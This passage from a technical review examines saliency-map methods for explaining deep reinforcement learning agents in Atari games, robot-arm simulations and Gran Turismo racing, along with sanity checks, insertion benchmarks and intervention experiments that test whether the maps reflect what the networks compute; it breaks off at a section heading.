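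Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent. The maps alone don't establish that, because the blur leaves the agent's memory intact. An agent that follows the ball closely from memory could produce the same map as one that runs through a fixed routine. Changing how the opponent moves would help tell them apart. The bright ball after the shot is weak evidence about how the agent plays, since neither paddle can affect the outcome by then.

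When the researchers shrank the memory vector slightly, the Pong and Breakout policies changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. This fits the idea that the agent relies on memory when the ball is dark on the map, but the researchers point out that the policy may be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. They found no clear pattern in Space Invaders and call the results preliminary.

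Video of the agent playing Space Invaders didn't show whether it was firing into dense groups of aliens or picking out individuals. The actor's map highlighted one alien before the agent fired, and the critic's map then highlighted the same alien. The researchers inferred that the agent was aiming. The order makes sense because the choice of action depends on the target before the shot, and the expected reward depends on it afterwards. Both maps were also bright just above the agent's ship. The researchers suggest that the agent may be checking whether it has cover or a clear shot, but the maps can't distinguish between these two explanations.

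Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the brick wall, so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel sites to be bright on the saliency maps from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map was nearly dark at first, lit up at the far left of the wall 20 frames later, and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. However, the critic's map shows only that the estimate of future reward had come to depend on those bricks, which could happen when a tunnel is nearly open, whether or not the actor had aimed for it. Later experiments that changed the game itself have also challenged the tunneling interpretation.

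### Agents that play badly

In three other games, the same method never produced an agent that could beat human players. Here the researchers could compare the bright areas with what a competent player needs to see:

| Game | Bright on the map | Dark on the map | What the researchers inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | corridors of the maze | the ghosts and Pac-Man's own figure | the agent locates itself by the corridors it has cleared of dots |
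| Frostbite | the goal at the top of the screen | the platform to jump to next | a distracting object holds the agent back |
| Enduro, a car race | distant mountains | a rival car | the agent steers by the mountains |

The Ms. Pac-Man agents visibly failed to avoid ghosts, and the maps suggested that this was because the ghosts barely influenced their choice of action. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. They suggest that this signal was too sparse for the agent to learn that ghosts are dangerous. An agent that is caught still loses the points it would have collected later, so it could learn to avoid ghosts from the rewards, but only indirectly. Training a new agent with a penalty for being caught would test the explanation.

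### A test with a known answer

Researchers could not check whether the maps for the Pong and Breakout agents were right, because they did not know beforehand what those agents relied on. Greydanus and colleagues designed the hint-pixel experiment to address this problem. They added a strip of pixels at the top of the screen, with one position for each possible action. For one group of agents, they lit only the position of the action that a strong "expert" agent was most likely to take. They trained these agents to predict the expert's policy, which is easiest to do by reading the answer from the strip and ignoring the game.

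The control agents' strips held random values, so these agents had to rely on the game itself. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when the two groups appeared to play the same way.

In all three games, the maps of the agents with useful hints were bright on the hint strip, while those of the control agents were bright on objects in the game. Greydanus (2017) put videos of two of the Breakout agents online, with and without the maps, and a survey of 31 students suggested that the maps also help non-experts tell the agents apart.

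This is the strongest positive evidence in the paper, because the researchers knew what a correct map should show before they made one. In the other cases they looked at a map and then thought of a strategy to fit it, which can be done for almost any bright object. The control group also rules out the possibility that the method simply highlights small, high-contrast marks, because in that case the strip would have lit up for both groups, since both had one.

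The hint pixels were an easy test, though, because the strip never moves, sits apart from the game's objects and contains the whole answer, and blurring it destroys most of that information. The shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found in Pong was harder to spot because people expect a map to highlight the opponent's paddle. The hint-pixel experiment shows that a blur map can expose a cue that should have no influence at all, but it didn't test the harder task of ranking several cues that could all reasonably matter. It also couldn't fully check the maps of the agents with useful hints, because those maps sometimes highlighted the ball too and nobody knew how much each agent really used it.

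### How the maps change during training

Greydanus and colleagues also saved copies of their agents every 10 million frames and ran them all on the same images. For half-trained Space Invaders agents, the maps centred on the shield in front of the player's ship, and the researchers inferred that these agents were firing upwards without aiming. Maps for later copies highlighted targets, including the valuable ship at the top of the screen. The example frames came from games played by the fully trained agents, so early copies may have been responding to situations they rarely reached in their own games.

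Beylier and colleagues measured this kind of change by training ten agents with each of four algorithms and tracking each object's share of the map. In Breakout, every agent's map first shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before the agent's score had noticeably improved. The algorithms then diverged, with DQN and a variant called QR-DQN ending with about 60% of the map's total on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO.

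The researchers then changed the color of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their score, while the actor-critic agents played as well as before. Recoloring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks harmed none of the agents. QR-DQN's weakness could not be seen from its score in the normal game, where QR-DQN, A2C and PPO had all reached about 400 points. The share of the map on the bricks was a sign of the weakness, and Beylier and colleagues found the same pattern with three other ways of making the maps.

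In a two-ball version of Pong, one ball earned no reward but still received a share of the score on the maps. In 100 controlled trials, in which each of 20 agents could reach only one of the balls, the agents usually went for the rewarded ball but sometimes chose the worthless one.

### Robot arms in simulation

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) is one of the most detailed studies outside Atari. The researchers trained agents to reach a red ball with two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, using a 64 × 64 color camera image. Some agents also received readings of their own joints. Half of the agents trained with domain randomisation, which changes the colors and textures of everything except the target at every step. Exposure to thousands of odd-looking simulations is meant to prepare an agent for the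 real world.

Dai and colleagues compared an occlusion method with two gradient-based ones. Grad-CAM works on the feature maps $A^k$, the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer produces. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the output $F$ over its $mn$ cells, adds them up and keeps the positive part:

$$S = \max\Bigl(\sum_k w_k A^k,\, 0\Bigr), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

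Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, and adds up the gradients on the way to the real image $x$:

$$S_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Unlike an ordinary gradient, integrated gradients give a score to a white ball even when the output stopped rising at 20% grey, because they include the rise in output between black and 20% grey.

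The researchers judged the occlusion maps the easiest to interpret, which is a judgment of plausibility rather than fidelity. They also found that when they blurred part of the image, some agents responded as if the blur were the target, which produced bright spots on the maps where there was nothing of interest. They reduced these false spots by replacing the blur with the same patch from an average of many frames, which roughly shows what the camera would normally see there.

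Next they placed a red cube beside the ball as a distractor and compared the maps with the agents' success. The last column gives the success rate of the best agent of each kind, whose map they showed, tested with the cube in nine different places. The other success rates are averages over five training runs.

| Agent | Joint readings | Cube on the map | Success without cube | Success with cube | Best agent, nine places |
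|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, randomised | no | dark | 98% | 91% | 50% |
| Fetch, randomised | yes | bright | 100% | 96% | 49% |
| Jaco, not randomised | no | bright | 100% | 27% | 18% |
| Jaco, not randomised | yes | faint | 100% | 26% | 20% |

Within each pair, the cube is much brighter on one map than on the other, but it does about the same harm in both cases. This may be because a map covers a single frame, while an attempt to reach the ball lasts up to 20 steps.

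The maps also made it hard to tell whether agents used the sight of the robot's arm. A Jaco agent without joint readings has to find its arm in the image, yet the randomised version's map looked empty there until the researchers searched for a faint trace. The map of the randomised Fetch agent with joint readings suggested that it didn't use the sight of its gripper, but when Dai and colleagues made the robot invisible, these agents' success fell from almost 100% to 2%. They acknowledge that part of the drop may come from how unfamiliar a scene without a robot is. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) adds some evidence that seeing the gripper matters. In tests of six robot policies, covering the gripper in the camera image reduced performance the most, and far more than covering the target object.

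### Racing cars and camera-driven robots

In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that drives from a 64 × 64 view of the track and sensor readings such as its speed. It beat the best lap times of more than 130,000 human players on each of three tracks. A sharper version of Grad-CAM highlighted the horizon and the tree line on straights, and the kerbs in tight bends. The researchers compared this to where human drivers look.

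The maps were also bright on the rear-view mirror, which is odd for a car racing alone. Vasco and colleagues inferred that the agent was using the view behind it to locate itself on the track. They then trained new agents with the mirror blacked out, and these were still faster than any human. The researchers concluded that the mirror's brightness in the maps was an artifact of training on a track that never changes. Their experiment shows that an agent can reach superhuman speed without the mirror, but the original agent may still have used it. Covering the mirror while that agent was driving would have tested this directly.

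Another of their tests supports the maps. The agents finished laps when the researchers blacked out 10% of all pixels at random, but drove much worse when the blacked-out pixels were ones the maps had highlighted, even though these made up at most 5% of the image. The comparison is somewhat biased in the maps' favor, because random black dots leave most of every object visible, whereas highlighted pixels tend to cluster, so blacking them out can hide a whole kerb.

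In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025), the agent races against 19 other cars. Integrated gradients highlighted the lower bodies and shadows of nearby cars and, on straights, the tree line and skyline. Lee and colleagues write that the agent looks at the cars "to assess overtaking opportunities", but that purpose is their inference, and a driver trying only to avoid a collision would need the same pixels. The maps also gave weight to earlier frames, from which the researchers inferred that the agent remembers where its opponents were. An agent they trained without a recurrent layer never overtook anyone, which is separate evidence that memory is important.

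Researchers also use maps simply to illustrate a result. *CMRL* (2026) presents Grad-CAM maps for a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images. Its maps are brighter on small, distant obstacles than a rival system's maps. This difference is consistent with the drone's better flying but doesn't show what caused it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, tried to use maps to predict how well a policy would cope with new conditions. They studied robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction, and that learn from demonstrations instead of by trial and error. Their method blurs random parts of the image and scores each part by how much the robot's predicted movement changes. They then calculate what fraction of the highest-scoring parts lies in areas that people have labelled irrelevant, such as the background. The policies relied more on background,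 texture and shadows in failed attempts, and policies with a high fraction coped less well with new conditions.

This makes the maps useful for more than explaining a single frame, because the forecast can be tested and found wrong. But the forecast depends on people knowing which parts of the scene are irrelevant. The same labels would probably class a tree line beside a racetrack as background, although a driver can use it to judge where the next bend begins.

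## Do the maps reflect what the network computes?

A trained agent's saliency map can't be checked directly, because nobody has a correct map to compare it with. People can mark where the ball is in a frame, but not how much the network relied on it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), a paper about image classifiers, points out that a map can closely match the labelled object and still be wrong about the model, if the model relies on the object's surroundings.

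Researchers sometimes test maps for classifiers by adding an artificial feature that a perfect classifier has to use, then checking whether the map highlights it. Huber and colleagues see no obvious way to do this with agents, because it is unclear how a policy trained to maximize distant rewards should respond to such a feature. The hint-pixel experiment came close to such a test, but only by training agents to copy an expert's moves.

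That leaves indirect tests, such as scrambling the network and checking whether the map changes. Another test shows the network partly covered frames and checks whether the pixels that score highest on the map have the most effect on the network's output. Huber and colleagues applied both tests to occlusion, the blur score, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They trained a DQN agent on each of four games and used 1,000 frames per game. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly.

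### Scrambling the network layer by layer

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should differ from those of the trained network. A sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues devised for classifiers in 2018 tests this in stages. The researcher randomizes the output layer's weights, then those of the next layer back as well, and so on through the network, making a new map of the same frame each time. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned, and may just be showing the edges in the picture.

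Huber and colleagues measured the similarity between old and new maps in three ways, comparing the ranking of the pixels, the local patterns and the edges. A map and its negative mark the same regions, so they also compared each old map with the negative of the new one and kept the higher score. Pairs of random maps scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on these measures, so a high score means a real resemblance.

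Most of the methods passed. The blur score failed most clearly, because its maps stayed similar when the output layer was made random. That layer turns what the network has detected into Q-values, so an agent with a random one chooses its actions arbitrarily. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action's Q-value, as occlusion does, made the maps depend strongly on the output layer.

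They suggest that the original score, which adds up the changes in all the Q-values, mostly measures a general disturbance in the outputs. Some algebra supports this. The output layer computes $q = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the list of 512 numbers from the layer before. If blurring a region shifts $h$ by $\Delta h$, the blur score is $\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. For independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and $n$ actions, its average is

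$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\right] = \tfrac12\, n\,\sigma^2\, \lVert \Delta h\rVert^2$$

On average, then, the map for a scrambled output layer shows how far the blur shifted $h$, which doesn't depend on the output layer. The more actions there are, the closer the map from a single random draw comes to this average. The trained layer's map can look much the same. With only one action, the change in the output also depends on the direction of the shift, so new weights give a different map.

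This result comes from DQN agents. Greydanus and colleagues made their Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders maps from actor-critic agents, but their actor score adds up the changes in all the logits in the same way, so those maps may have the same weakness.

LIME's maps also stayed similar, but only on the edge measure. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the borders between superpixels, which stay the same whatever the network has learned.

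Passing the check is weak evidence, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them. Huber and colleagues use the check only to find methods that don't work at all. Beylier and colleagues get a similar safeguard by following maps of the same test images through training. Because the images stay fixed, a change in an object's score must come from the weights and not from the object's size or edges.

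They also compared agents in a task where the right answer was partly known. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons. If the buttons never move, the agent can memorize each reach, but if they shift by 10 cm during training, it has to see them. The buttons did score higher in the maps of agents trained with moving buttons. However, these agents also did far worse at the task, averaging −4.5 points against 76.4, so the two groups differed in more than whether they needed to see the buttons.

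### Uncovering a frame in order of importance

The insertion test covers the whole frame with a fill, then uncovers pixels in order of their scores on the map, highest first. Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, and ran the network after each step. If the map is right, the first pixels uncovered should have the most influence, so the output should rise early. The result is the area under the curve of the output plotted against the share of the frame uncovered.

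For example, a frame might have three equal parts: one with the ball, one with the paddle and one empty. The Q-value is 0 with everything covered, 2 with only the ball visible, 1 with only the paddle visible, and 4 with both. If a map ranks the ball first and the paddle second, uncovering the parts in that order gives Q-values of 0, 2, 4 and 4. Dividing by the complete frame's value gives 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the area under that curve is 0.67. The reverse ranking gives 0, 0, 0.25 and 1 after the same division, and an area of 0.25.

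The deletion test reverses this by covering the highest-scoring pixels first, and a smaller area under the curve is better. Huber and colleagues left it out because it is so similar to how perturbation maps are made that it might give those maps unduly high ratings.

They ran the insertion test in four versions, using either black or random brightness as the fill and either the chosen action's Q-value or its advantage as the output. The Q-value version mainly tests whether a map finds what affects the state's value, and the advantage version tests whether it finds what favors the chosen action over the others. They divided each Q-value by that of the complete frame, because some Pac-Man frames had Q-values around 1 and others around 50.

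Every method has settings, such as the size of the patch, and researchers often adjust them until the maps look reasonable. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations and kept those that did best on the insertion test, excluding any that took more than about three seconds per map. To save time, they used ten frames, chosen because they ranked a sample of occlusion settings almost exactly as 1,000 Pac-Man frames did. This gave each method a decent chance to do well, but they tuned the maps on the same kind of test that they later used to grade them, so the results are closer to a best case than to an independent estimate of fidelity.

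These are the average areas for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| Map | Q-value, black fill | Q-value, random fill | Advantage, black fill | Advantage, random fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
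| Blur score | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME, best of three versions | 2.83 | 0.67 | 0.94 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

With black fill, black occlusion is best for the Q-value and SARFA with black circles is best for the advantage, but both do worse than a random map with random fill. Changing the patches from black to grey reverses occlusion's results, even though the agent and the frames are the same. RISE comes closest to doing well on all four versions, but it is well behind the best map in each.

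The paper's summary, that occlusion suits the state's value and SARFA the advantage, holds less well in the other games. These are the areas with black fill, for maps that also used black:

| Game | Q-value: occlusion | Q-value: best LIME | Q-value: random map | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: best LIME | Advantage: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.53 | 1.70 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
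| Frostbite | 5.65 | 5.12 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 7.48 | 2.13 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

LIME leads on the Q-value in two of the four games, and on both measures in Breakout. The results also vary widely from frame to frame, and LIME's result of 7.48 in Breakout has a standard deviation of 9.6.

The weakest results came from measuring the advantage with random fill. No method beat the random maps in Frostbite, where the random maps scored 0.40 and the best method 0.38, or in Space Invaders, where the scores were 0.89 and 0.87. These gaps are far too small to show that random maps are better. After Huber and colleagues switched occlusion to grey and SARFA to blur, both methods beat the random maps in these two games.

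The score display in Pac-Man is a good guide to how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to pick a direction. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted it, while all the other methods frequently did, which fits the split between value and choice.

Finer maps take much longer. On the graphics card that Huber and colleagues used, a blur map took about 23 seconds with a radius of one pixel, 6 seconds with two and 0.3 seconds with ten. RISE needed about 5 seconds for 3,000 masks, and LIME up to 34 seconds, depending on how it divided the frame. The time limit ruled out occlusion with one-pixel patches, which had the highest tuning score of any occlusion setting but took 11 seconds. Even the fastest of these maps was too slow to produce for each of an agent's 15 decisions a second.

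### Why the fill matters so much

Most of a Pac-Man frame is black after conversion to greyscale, so black occlusion gives empty space a score of zero and ranks highest the objects that raise the Q-value. An insertion test that starts from a black frame gives this ranking a high score, because only the non-black pixels change the frame when inserted.

Grey occlusion can give empty space a high score, because the grey patch itself may lower the Q-value. In a test with black fill, uncovering that space replaces black with black, so the curve stays flat. With random fill, uncovering it removes clutter, and the network may be responding to that. Random brightness also averages out to mid-grey, which probably helps the grey-patch maps further. This doesn't explain why the blurred maps also did better with random fill, a result Huber and colleagues call surprising.

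A high score therefore shows that the map and the test rely on the same definition of what counts as missing. Huber and colleagues conclude that no method shows in general which region mattered most. They think SARFA with black circles can show which objects' presence affected Pac-Man's choice of action, because covering an object in black deletes it in that game. On a bright background, black circles would not delete objects in this way, so the map would measure something else.

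A deeper problem is that neither kind of covered frame, half black or half noise, resembles the game frames the agent trained on. The network still outputs Q-values for covered frames, but training never adjusted those values towards real returns.

In the benchmark, agents sometimes gave covered frames implausible values. Huber and colleagues tried rescaling each curve to run from 0 for the fully covered frame to 1 for the complete one. This made the results much more erratic, which they attributed to agents sometimes valuing a fully covered frame above the real one. In Breakout the score never falls, so no position can have a negative return. Yet with random fill, the average area under the Q-value curve was negative for every method, because the agent gave the covered frames large negative values.

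Areas above 1 are also odd, because they mean that partly uncovered frames had a higher Q-value, on average, than the complete frame. This can be reasonable, since a map that scores ghosts negatively uncovers them last, and a maze without ghosts is worth more. But the network may also be overvaluing a strange image, and the area alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Work on classifiers has produced several remedies. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) starts the insertion test from a blurred image to stay closer to the training data. But the training data of an agent that plays a game doesn't include blurred screens either. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that fixed fills distorted such tests, which led researchers to develop more natural fills. It adds that the results also depend on the size of the covered pieces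 and on which output the test tracks.

The same study describes a benchmark that removes the high-scoring pixels and trains a new model on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the model. On it, several methods did about as well as random rankings. Retraining an agent takes a lot of computation, and the new agent may learn a different policy, so the test would no longer assess explanations of the original agent.

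### Do newer methods do better?

VisionMask, the mask-making network of Zuo and colleagues, has the best published scores among recent methods for agents. They tested it in six environments against five other methods, including Explainer, a trained mask network for image classifiers. "Accuracy" is the share of frames on which the agent picks the same action after the mask has hidden the rest of the image. All figures are percentages, and lower is better for deletion:

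| Map | Ms. Pac-Man: accuracy | Deletion | Insertion | Highway driving: accuracy | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 84.5 | 32.7 | 37.7 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 23.6 |
| RISE | 92.6 | 26.2 | 45.7 | 82.5 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| Blur score | 46.1 | 39.1 | 14.2 | 92.7 | 20.9 | 24.7 |
| SARFA | 42.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 97.6 | 20.4 | 25.6 |
| Explainer | 97.6 | 19.6 | 59.2 | 95.0 | 20.4 | 24.4 |
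| VisionMask | 98.7 | 17.0 | 62.8 | 98.1 | 19.8 | 25.8 |

VisionMask led on all three measures in every environment except Super Mario Bros., where RISE had a slightly better deletion score. Its lead was large in some games and tiny in the driving simulator.

These measures favor VisionMask, however, because its training rewards masks that leave the agent's action unchanged, which is almost the definition of accuracy. The blur score and SARFA produce rankings and were not designed to mask the image. A mask that hides nothing would also trivially get the highest accuracy. RISE gets 80.5% in Super Mario Bros. with maps whose scores are spread almost evenly over the frame. VisionMask avoids this by penalizing the mask's size.

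The fill also matters in the insertion and deletion tests. In the pseudo-code that Zuo and colleagues published with an earlier version, these tests hide pixels with the same reference image that VisionMask trains with, usually one that resembles the game's background. This keeps the test frames more natural than black or noise would. But it also gives VisionMask an advantage over methods that use blur or black, since Huber and colleagues' results depended strongly on matching fills. When Zuo and colleagues varied VisionMask's own fill in Super Mario Bros., its insertion score was 67.5 with the background, 56.9 with blur and 51.7 with black. They do acknowledge a matching effect that favors a competitor, RISE. Its maps were the steadiest under small changes to the image, which they attribute to RISE using the same kind of perturbation as their steadiness test.

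Mask size could be another source of bias. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) proves that, for masks whose values are close to 0 or 1, the insertion test favors larger masks and the deletion test doesn't. VisionMask's results show little sign of this bias. Raising the limit on the mask's area from 0.1 to 0.4 left its insertion score at 57.0.

The sanity check is more awkward for VisionMask, which, once trained, makes its maps from the image alone. Randomising every layer of the agent would leave the map unchanged until someone trained a new VisionMask for the randomised agent. Zuo and colleagues' five measures don't include a sanity check of either kind. The advantage of the design is speed. VisionMask made maps for 970 Super Mario frames in 10 seconds, not counting training, while RISE took 52 minutes and LIME almost 26 hours.

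Maps that are part of the network need no choice of fill, but they can be in the wrong place. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, point out that such maps are usually computed on a coarse grid inside the network, and that stretching the grid to the size of the screen shifts them. In the standard DQN, the last of the 20 columns after the first layer covers a window that starts at pixel 76, but stretching the columns over 84 pixels puts its start at pixel 79.8. An error of nearly four pixels is enough to miss the ball in Pong, and overlapping windows in later layers blur the location further.

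Pham and Cangelosi's agent computes its attention mask from windows that don't overlap, so each mask value corresponds to a distinct region of the image. They report clear masks in all 57 Atari games they tried. A region's mask value doesn't establish how much that region matters, because the mask only scales features down, and later layers can scale them up again.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, are working to supply the missing ground truth. They build on a 2017 study in which two neuroscientists, Jonas and Kording, applied the standard methods of their field to a simple microprocessor. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip works. A cheaper version of the same chip runs the Atari 2600, so Maier and colleagues rebuilt the whole console in software that gradients can flow through. Both of their versions reproduce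 64 games exactly, matching every pixel and byte of memory.

Because the console's full mechanism is known, a researcher could make a gradient map of it and check the map against the program that drew the screen. The gradients are approximations, since a bit jumps between 0 and 1 and has no slope, so errors in the map could come from the approximation rather than the saliency method. So far Maier and colleagues have only traced how the joystick affects the screen and have not compared saliency methods on the console. Even a method that explains the console correctly could fail on a neural network that plays its games.

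## Do the stories people read into maps survive experiment?

A saliency map only scores pixels, so a claim such as "the agent is aiming at that alien" is a person's interpretation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) counted how often researchers had tested their interpretations, then ran three tests of their own. Saulières's survey, which lists 32 works on saliency maps for agents, refers readers to their paper for a detailed analysis of how the field uses these maps.

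### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Atrey and colleagues started with 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of four kinds of map. In 11 of them they found 46 claims that used a map as evidence about an agent's behavior.

| Kind of map | Claims | Offer an explanation | Come with a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
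| Attention layer | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treat a bright area as what the agent is focusing on, and 40 go on to explain the agent's behavior. Eight of the claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, including those about aiming in Space Invaders and the "tunneling mode" in Breakout, and none of the eight was tested further. Their hint-pixel experiment is not among the 46.

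Two of the three tested claims came from one paper. Its maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions, so the researchers put an extra pellet beside a route the agent had taken in training. The agent left the pellet and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left, which worked against a triangular formation of ships. When the researchers inverted the triangle, the agent used the same approach and failed. The third claim, from another paper, was that an agent playing Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, hadn't learned what a low oxygen meter means. The researchers suspected this from their maps, and when they ran more games, suffocation was the main cause of death.

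All three experiments supported the story they tested, and each story made the agent look bad. None of the stories that credited the agent with skill, such as aiming or planning a tunnel, were tested by experiment.

Some of the claims would be hard to test as written. One is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and another is that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly reached its target. Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious experiment could disprove the first claim. A narrower version would be testable, for instance that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies in the same position.

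The survey covers papers from 2015 to 2019, so the 7% that came with experiments describes the early literature. Some later researchers followed up their maps with experiments. Vasco and colleagues, for example, blacked out the pixels their maps had highlighted.

### Writing a story so that it can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims:

$$\{\text{concept } X\} \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behavior } B\}$$

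The Breakout story is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. A map is evidence only that the bricks are salient. Testing the other two claims requires an experiment that changes the game in a way for which the story gives a definite prediction.

What the experimenter changes matters a lot. Saliency methods alter the pixels after the game has drawn them, whereas a game-state intervention alters the positions, speeds or score from which the game draws them. The change then carries over into later frames, so a ball moved to the left continues from there. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

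| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | stays | stays | adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | stays | mirroring the Breakout screen |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes too | teleporting the player |

In the study of causation, a "fat-hand" intervention changes more than the experimenter intended. Testing the tunnel story requires a semantics-preserving change, one that moves the tunnel but leaves it a tunnel.

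Such changes are awkward to make in the original Atari programs, so the experiments use rewritten games. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) rebuilds Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a simpler relative of Pac-Man. A researcher can pause a game, edit its state as text and resume it. Agents trained with three algorithms did about as well in the rewritten Breakout and Amidar as in the originals. Space Invaders scores aren't comparable, because the rewrite has only the first level.

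Atrey and colleagues trained A2C agents without a memory layer on Breakout and Amidar. They made gradient, blur and object maps of the same altered states and scored each object by the average saliency in a box around it.

### Moving the tunnel

The first experiment began with a Breakout frame in which the tunnel through the bricks was bright on the blur map. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the brightness should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers mirrored the bricks from left to right, then mirrored the ball and paddle as well, but the pattern did not follow in either case. They also slid the bricks sideways by different amounts, and the tunnel became fainter when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. The paddle's position on the right might have explained this, so they moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The brightness still depended on the tunnel's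 position on the screen.

This counts against a general ability to aim at tunnels, but it doesn't rule out a narrower habit. A network doesn't automatically treat left and right alike, so an agent that always digs in one place may have learned about tunnels only there. The experiment also measured saliency, not where the ball went.

Tosch and colleagues measured where the ball went, using an agent trained with PPO. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of complete, and recorded how many steps the agent took to hit that brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should finish them quickly wherever they are. The agent cleared one central column very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks at the upper left a little more slowly, but the rest all took about equally long. The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps, and the researchers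 saw the agent send the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like.

Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, most of which the agent had never met in training. It generally coped well, though its scores varied a lot, so it wasn't simply replaying a memorized game. On some vertical launches, it kept bouncing the ball straight up and down off the middle of the paddle without making progress, which shows that an agent can be good at returning the ball without having a plan for where to send it.

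Neither experiment used the agent that Greydanus and colleagues described, which learned with a different algorithm and had a memory. That agent may have aimed at tunnels, but the bright bricks on its map are weak evidence that it did, because similar brightness in another agent depended on the tunnel's location.

### Changing the displayed score

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might be using the score as a clock to choose its next move. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 runs.

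Reward suffered under all four changes, usually because the agent died early, and the damage was clearest when the score jumped about. Yet the brightness of the score on the object maps followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. The researchers then correlated the two differences from normal play, the one in reward and the one in saliency:

| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
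|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one value from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The largest of the object-map correlations is 0.274, so one quantity accounts for under 8% of the variation in the other. The paper's main text describes all but one of the four correlations as statistically insignificant, but according to the p-values in its appendix, only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. With 1,000 time steps, even a very weak relationship can pass a significance test, so these p-values don't make the maps reliable explanations. Some of the correlation may also arise because the researchers set the saliency to zero once an agent had died.

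Atrey and colleagues conclude that a saliency map doesn't determine how the agent will behave, since very different play can produce nearly the same map. They are right, but the experiment also confirms that the agent was sensitive to the score display, as the maps had indicated. A human player would mostly ignore the display, but tampering with it harmed the agent. The maps couldn't show what the agent used the score for, or which changes to it would be fatal. The result is also consistent with the clock story, since an agent that used the score as a clock would be expected to blunder when the score was scrambled.

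### Moving the enemies

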